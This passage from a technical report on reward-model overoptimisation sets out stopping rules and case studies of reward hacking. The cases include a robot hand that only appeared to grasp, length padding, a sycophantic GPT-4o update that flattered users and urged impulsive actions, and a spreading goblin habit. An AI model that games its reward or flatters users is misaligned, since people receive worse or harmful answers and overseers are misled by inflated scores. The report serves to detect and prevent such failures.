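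If responses grow much longer during training, the run deserves a closer look, but length alone is a poor reason to stop it. In Mahmoud's medical runs, responses became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge and 2.8 times as long under the strong one. A developer who stopped when length doubled would have ended both runs, although HealthBench scores held up in one of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a correction meant to remove the incentive for long responses didn't relieve overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

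An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same response. The developer can watch how much they disagree, or train on a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. Aouad and colleagues cite two papers from 2023 as evidence that this helps: *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, and *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, whose subtitle adds that ensembles don't eliminate reward hacking. Here again, the models can share errors. If five reward models all learned from annotators who like long answers, they will agree that a padded answer is excellent. The Adv-RM experiments also found that disagreement barely tracked quality on ordinary responses, so a small rise in disagreement early in a run is weak evidence of a problem.

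Two newer alarms use information that the run already produces. For runs with rubrics, Mahmoud's team proposes the self-internalisation gap. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view, and the developer measures how much less likely the policy would be to write those responses without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks. In all four main runs, the measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judges' training reward kept rising until or nearly until the end. The team ran each configuration only once. The measure needs no outside judge, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

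Wang's team built an agent that reads the training logs, compares early and late responses, and looks for a pattern that becomes more common as scores rise. It had access to the proxy scores but not the reference scores. On the six hacked runs, its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, and it cost about 5 cents a run. A simpler monitor, which examined sampled steps one at a time, missed three of the six. But all six runs contained a planted flaw that left visible traces in the text. The team also didn't report how often the agent raises an alarm on a healthy run, which a developer would need to know before letting it stop a run.

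Human judgement is the most direct of these quality checks, but training can distort it too. Wen's team found that people approved more wrong answers after RLHF, so judges need time to check facts. Judges' ordinary mistakes also pull measured win rates towards 50%. If a judge picks the better response 75% of the time, a policy whose response is better in 40% of comparisons will appear to win 45%.

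### A schedule and rules for stopping

Before the run, the developer sets aside prompts that training won't use and, based on earlier runs with the same method, sets limits on the number of steps and the KL divergence. The developer also writes down the stopping rules in advance, because people who have just watched the reward climb for a week are badly placed to devise them.

1. Every 25 steps, save a checkpoint and record the reward, KL divergence and response length. Have a panel compare the policy's responses with the starting policy's, using judges with and without the rubric if there is one.
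2. Every 100 steps, have people compare the current policy with the best checkpoint so far on 400 prompts, without knowing which is which.
3. At the same time, draw 16 responses from the current policy to each of another 400 prompts. Have people compare the highest-scoring one with one of the others picked at random.
4. Bring the human checks forward if the reward rises while the panel's verdict stays flat or falls for two checks in a row, or if a new habit starts to spread among the highest-scoring responses.

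Step 3 gives an early warning because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common. The policy's usual responses later in training are likely to resemble its highest-scoring responses now. If people like those less than the policy's ordinary responses, further training will probably do harm, even if the average is still good.

With 400 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is 4.9 points. The developer pauses the run if either human comparison gives a win rate of 45% or lower, and repeats that comparison on 800 new prompts, where the margin is 3.5 points. The developer stops the run if the new win rate is also below 50% by more than the margin. The repeat is necessary because ten checks with two comparisons each would give about a 40% chance of at least one false pause, even if every true win rate were 50%. Requiring both results lowers the chance of a false stop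 to about 1%.

The run also stops if it reaches either limit, or if two checks in a row show no gain over the best checkpoint, where a gain means a win rate of at least 55%. In each case the developer returns to the best checkpoint. If the same kind of worthless response appears several times among the highest-scoring ones, that is reason to pause, whatever the averages are.

Suppose a developer applies these rules to a run with a limit of 30 nats. The table continues past the point where the run should have stopped, to show what each rule would have done.

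| Step | KL, nats | Reward | Panel: win rate against starting policy | People: win rate against best earlier checkpoint | People: highest-scoring against random response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.9 | 62% | 60% | 58% |
| 200 | 8 | 1.6 | 68% | 55% | 54% |
| 300 | 15 | 2.2 | 71% | 49% | 43% |
| 400 | 24 | 2.7 | 72% | 42% | 38% |

At step 300, the reward and the panel's verdict are still rising, and human judges see no clear difference between the current policy and the one from step 200. But they prefer the highest-scoring response to a random one only 43% of the time, so the developer pauses the run. On 800 new prompts, the figure is 44%, so the developer stops the run and goes back to step 200. The judges read the highest-scoring responses and find that many cite studies that don't exist. The panel couldn't look the studies up, so it had made the same mistake as the reward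 model.

Without the check on the highest-scoring responses, the run would have continued to step 400, where people prefer the step 200 checkpoint to the current one. The KL limit would have allowed it to run even longer. Comparing the policy only with its starting point would also have been misleading, because the step 400 policy would still have looked like an improvement. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the win rates in the table imply that people would prefer the step 400 policy to the starting policy 57% of the time, down from about 65% for the step 200 policy.

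The developer now has labels on the kind of response that the reward model misjudged, and can use some of them to train a new one. Under the formula for reinforcement learning from Gao and colleagues, splitting a run of distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold reward. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a run with a single reward model peaks at a gold reward of 1.8, and replacing the reward model halfway to that peak would add 1.2. This calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances simply add up, and Gao's team didn't test either assumption. The new reward model also has new errors, so it has to pass the earlier checks, on responses from the step-200 policy, before training resumes.

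## Past failures and what earlier checks had shown

Developers and researchers have described several cases in which a learned reward taught a policy the wrong thing. They usually explain what the proxy was, and often which checks it had passed and what exposed the failure. They seldom say which check would have caught the failure sooner, so that mostly has to be inferred from how each failure worked.

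### When the labels were wrong

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on rewards learned from people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The robot's reward came from a model fitted to the choices of people who saw that camera view.

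The post mentions no checks on this task and doesn't say how the team noticed the problem. As a check in the general method, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, kept about 37% of the comparisons out of each reward model's training and used them to limit overfitting. The reward model for grasping would probably have done well on such comparisons, because people labelled them from the same misleading view as the training comparisons. Unanimous labels would have been no safer, because the view could mislead every labeller, just as the readers accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF.

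The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Showing people some clips from a second angle, or using a sensor to record whether the hand was touching the object, would probably have exposed the problem early.

### When the policy left the test data behind

The same project produced a failure without any mistaken labels. In one experiment, Christiano's team trained reward models only on comparisons from the start of training, labelled by a program that knew the true reward. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. The failure was visible in the game's real score. A test on more clips from the start of training would probably have missed it, because those clips came from a policy that could barely play. The team concluded that people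 need to keep labelling new behaviour as the policy changes, which was already part of its standard method.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes a similar failure in text, which OpenAI's team also found by looking for it. The team trained policies against one reward model with a range of KL penalties, and had labellers compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. When a 28-year-old man asked how to take up gymnastics, one heavily optimised policy began its summary "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

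These are some of the checks that the project's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model passed or nearly passed:

| Test | Reward model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a labeller about news summaries | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Prefers a summary after a small edit to improve it | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| The same, when the edit made the summary shorter | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| Prefers the original to a version that swaps people's roles | 97.2% | |

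These results are for the final reward model. The garbled summaries came from optimising an earlier, closely related version, so the results are only indirect evidence of how that version performed. The final model was also less accurate on summaries from a trained policy, agreeing with labellers 62.3% of the time, compared with 55.8% for always choosing the longer summary.

Having people judge policies at several strengths of optimisation was the right check, but an automatic check might have given an earlier warning. The overoptimised policy used the same odd phrases, including a misspelling of "thought", in summaries of unrelated posts, and a program could have counted phrases that recurred across prompts. Auditing the starting policy's highest-scoring responses would have been less useful, because the policy that wrote these summaries had a KL divergence of 250 from the starting policy,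 which best-of-N reaches only at an N of about $10^{109}$. Reinforcement learning uses more divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation, so a smaller sample might have shown the start of the decline, but probably not text this strange.

### When accuracy hid a preference for length

In the third row of the table, the reward model was 14 points less likely than people to prefer an improvement that shortened the summary, which was an early sign of another failure. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) later measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length alone in *A Long Way to Go*. They used three datasets: WebGPT, which has people's choices between long answers to questions; Stack, which has answers to technical questions ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, which has conversations and machine-made preferences.

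| Measurement | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's ranking accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between score and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the rise in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
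| Win rate against the starting policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting policy, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The team calculated the fifth row by sorting responses by length into bands 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly all the increase in reward came from longer answers.

For the last row, the team replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

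$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, a response of 117 tokens earns 0.75 whatever it says. Policies trained on this formula did about as well as those trained on the learned reward.

The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and they may be biased towards longer answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, though, because choosing the longest of eight WebGPT responses from the starting policy gave longer text than training on the formula did, yet that text won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal's team suggests that the KL penalty kept the trained policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add detail.

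The reward models had passed two common checks. They beat guessing on held-out pairs, and the policies trained on them beat the starting policy. Ranking accuracy couldn't have exposed the length bias. On WebGPT, adding training pairs that matched some responses with the wrong prompt raised accuracy only from 61.5% to 62.5%, but cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to 0.35. On Stack, balancing the training data by length cut accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, but the resulting policy wrote much shorter answers and beat the standard one in 57% of comparisons.

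Two quick checks would probably have caught the problem. One is to compare the reward model's accuracy with that of always choosing the longer response. The other is to score several responses to each prompt and correlate the scores with length, which needs no labels. Longer answers can be better, so a high correlation doesn't prove a fault, but it is a reason to have people compare responses of similar length. Reading the reward model's most confident errors might also have worked, since in training most of them favoured the longer response.

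Length bias has remained a problem even for developers who know about it. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the team behind a reasoning model trained its judge on responses of varied length and on adversarial examples. Offline checks and fixes still often failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began, so the team monitored length during training and recalibrated the judge whenever the policy started writing longer answers without solving more problems.

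Responses can also grow longer for reasons other than the reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of training failures, describes runs in which the median length kept climbing while correctness levelled off, typically between steps 100 and 200. The fix changed how training averages the loss over tokens and left the reward as it was. A developer should therefore compare the scores of longer responses with those of shorter versions before blaming the reward model.

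### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a faulty reward affected ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the service. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI explained the episode in a short post soon afterwards and a longer one on 2 May.

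The longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a reward that combined many signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The post doesn't explain how clicks became a reward, but reinforcement learning has to score responses that no user has seen, so OpenAI presumably trained a model to predict the clicks.

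The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither post reports an experiment that separates the changes, so we don't know how much each contributed.

Changes to a reward can be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. Suppose the old reward scores an honest answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.25. Each change would pass a separate test, because the honest answer would still lead by 0.35. With all three, the honest answer trails by 0.15, and training starts to favour flattery.

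Before release, the update went through several checks:

- **Offline evaluations** of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good.
- **A/B tests**, which gave the new version to a small share of users, suggested that they liked it.
- **Safety evaluations** focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

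The testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o update didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. It released the update on the strength of good test results despite a few testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

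The A/B tests were probably weaker evidence than they seemed. They measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which reflect much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, so they probably shared any bias towards agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and a brief A/B test also measures only short-term feedback. The expert testers gave the only warning, perhaps because they judged the model against OpenAI's intentions and weren't restricted to questions written in advance.

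By Sunday, within two days of wide use, user feedback and internal signals had made the failure clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early and comment on it. The first two changes address this failure most directly. Volunteers can describe problems that clicks don't reveal, but they may enjoy flattery as much as other users do.

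OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the company could have built pairs of honest and flattering answers whose labels didn't depend on users' taste. Scoring a few hundred such pairs with the old and new combined rewards would probably have shown the shift before training began.

### A habit that looked harmless in any one response

A later failure at OpenAI was much less serious but harder to see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The problem had not shown up as a drop in an evaluation score or a jump in a training measurement. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to count how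 often they appeared.

The increase didn't look alarming at first. After the next jump, with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that a "Nerdy" personality option accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. The team then compared responses to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for being suitably nerdy tended to be higher for the responses with creature words. OpenAI doesn't say whether that reward came from a fitted model or a judge with instructions.

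OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion when it was off. The company suspects a loop in which later models learned from text written by earlier ones. It retired the personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training by then, and it used the words even more.

Most of the checks covered so far would have missed this, because they assess one response or one pair at a time. People could reasonably prefer a single answer that mentions a goblin, since the mention may be charming. The fault appears only across many answers. Suppose one response in 10,000 mentions a goblin and the rate rises by 175%. Someone who read 1,000 of the new responses would have a 76% chance of seeing no goblins, but a program that counted words in 100,000 responses would find about 28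 mentions, up from 10. Comparing word counts between versions, then checking whether the reward favours the words that have spread, would probably have exposed the habit much earlier.

### Turning a failure into a permanent test

The developer first saves the bad responses with their prompts, their scores, and the versions of the policy and reward model that produced them. The developer then creates new pairs of responses that isolate the fault. After the GPT-4o episode, for instance, a prompt might describe a plan to put all of one's savings into a friend's café. One response praises the plan, and the other is just as warm but explains the risk. People confirm that the second response is better before the pair is added to the test.

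The test also needs pairs where the response with the suspected feature is the better one, as with refusals in RewardBench 2's Safety domain, so some users should have good plans that deserve agreement. The two kinds of pair need separate scores because an overall score can hide a bias, as it did in the summarisation project. The reward model there nearly matched people across all improving edits, and its bias showed only in the result for edits that shortened the summary.

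The developer should run the pairs through each reward signal and through the combined reward, because the combined reward can fail even if every signal passes. A second part of the test measures how often the trained policy shows the fault on prompts that don't mention it. This part matters more for habits like the goblins, because the pairs alone can't show overuse.

The developer should keep the test pairs out of the reward model's training data, as with other confirmed failures. The developer should also repeat a failed test on fresh pairs before blocking a release, because a sound model with a 5% chance of failing each of 40 independent tests will fail at least one of them 87% of the time.

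### Whether tests for old failures catch new ones

Tests built this way are good at catching faults that recur, but they can miss new kinds. Length bias has recurred often enough to justify a permanent test, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. But that test wouldn't have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, and a test for sycophancy wouldn't have measured how often a model mentioned goblins.

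Fixing a known fault can cause a new one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average in the earlier RewardBench 2 table. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the responses, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither change happened without the penalty. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the fix worked.

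The experiment used one small policy and one reward model. Short answers also have less room for caveats, so brevity alone may explain some of the added confidence, though the fall in accuracy is harder to explain that way.

This invented example shows how such a substitution can happen:

| Response | True quality | Score before the fix | Score after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, careful and correct | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
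| Long, padded and correct | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Short, overconfident and wrong | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Before the fix, training favours the padded answer, which has a quality of 0.5, and afterwards it favours the overconfident one, which has a quality of 0. If the test set pairs only careful answers with padded ones, the fix raises the reward model's accuracy from 0 to 100% while making the policy worse.

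Lamparth and colleagues give a general version of this argument. A common fix is to estimate, on a set of test responses, how much each unit of length adds to the score when other features are held constant. The developer then subtracts that amount:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\,\phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi$ is the length and $g$ the estimated effect. On the same test responses, the remaining effect of length is exactly zero, so the reward model is certain to pass. But the trained policy writes different responses, on which length may still matter and other features may matter more. The team proves that no score computed only on the original test responses can always distinguish a real fix from a substitution, even if the tester knows every response's true quality. In a survey of 30 published works on reducing such biases, it found none that reported enough evidence to make the distinction. *One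 Bias After Another* (2026) reports a case where a correction strengthened a bias, raising the rank correlation between one reward model's scores and length from 0.37 to 0.44.

The team recommends testing a fix on responses produced by optimisation, with at least two policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. This would have caught the overconfidence. But a list of features covers only the faults someone thought to include, so the developer also needs a measure of overall quality. In Lamparth's experiment, accuracy on open-ended questions fell, which measuring confidence alone would not have shown.

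A developer with a long record of failures can use a standard statistical rule, the Good-Turing estimate, to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of an unseen kind. That chance is roughly the share of recorded failures that are the only one of their kind. If 12 of 40 failures are one-offs, the chance is about 30%. The estimate assumes that future failures arise in the same way as past ones, so it will probably be too low after a change like adding a new reward signal.

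To find faults that no one has identified yet, the developer has to rely on open-ended checks. People can read the highest-scoring responses and say what bothers them, and a program can list the words and phrases that have become more common since the last version. In both OpenAI cases, people sensed that something was wrong before anyone measured it. A vague complaint is weak evidence for blocking a release, but it is a good reason to write a new test and run it before releasing.

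### Failures and checks

| Failure | Proxy | Checks passed | What exposed it | Check likely to have caught it sooner (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand that only appeared to grasp, 2017 | Reward model fitted to choices between clips | None reported for this task | Not reported | A second camera angle |
| Endless Pong rallies, 2017 | Reward model fitted only to early clips | None reported | The game's real score | Labels on the current policy's play |
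| Garbled summaries, 2020 | Early version of a reward model | Not reported; a later version nearly matched people on several tests | Labellers' comparisons at several strengths of optimisation | A count of phrases repeated across unrelated posts |
| Reward for length, 2023 | Reward models for three datasets | Accuracy above chance; policies beat the starting policy | Comparing responses of similar length, and training on length alone | Correlation between score and length on the same prompt |
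| Sycophantic GPT-4o, 2025 | Combined reward with added user feedback | Offline evaluations and A/B tests | Feedback and internal signals after release | Honest and flattering answers scored by the combined reward |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | Reward for a nerdy personality | No evaluation raised an alarm | Complaints from users and staff, then an audit of the reward | Word counts compared between versions |
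| Overconfidence after a length penalty, 2026 | Reward model with a penalty per token | Length fell; multiple-choice accuracy held | Measuring confidence and open-ended accuracy in the trained policy | The same measurements early in training |
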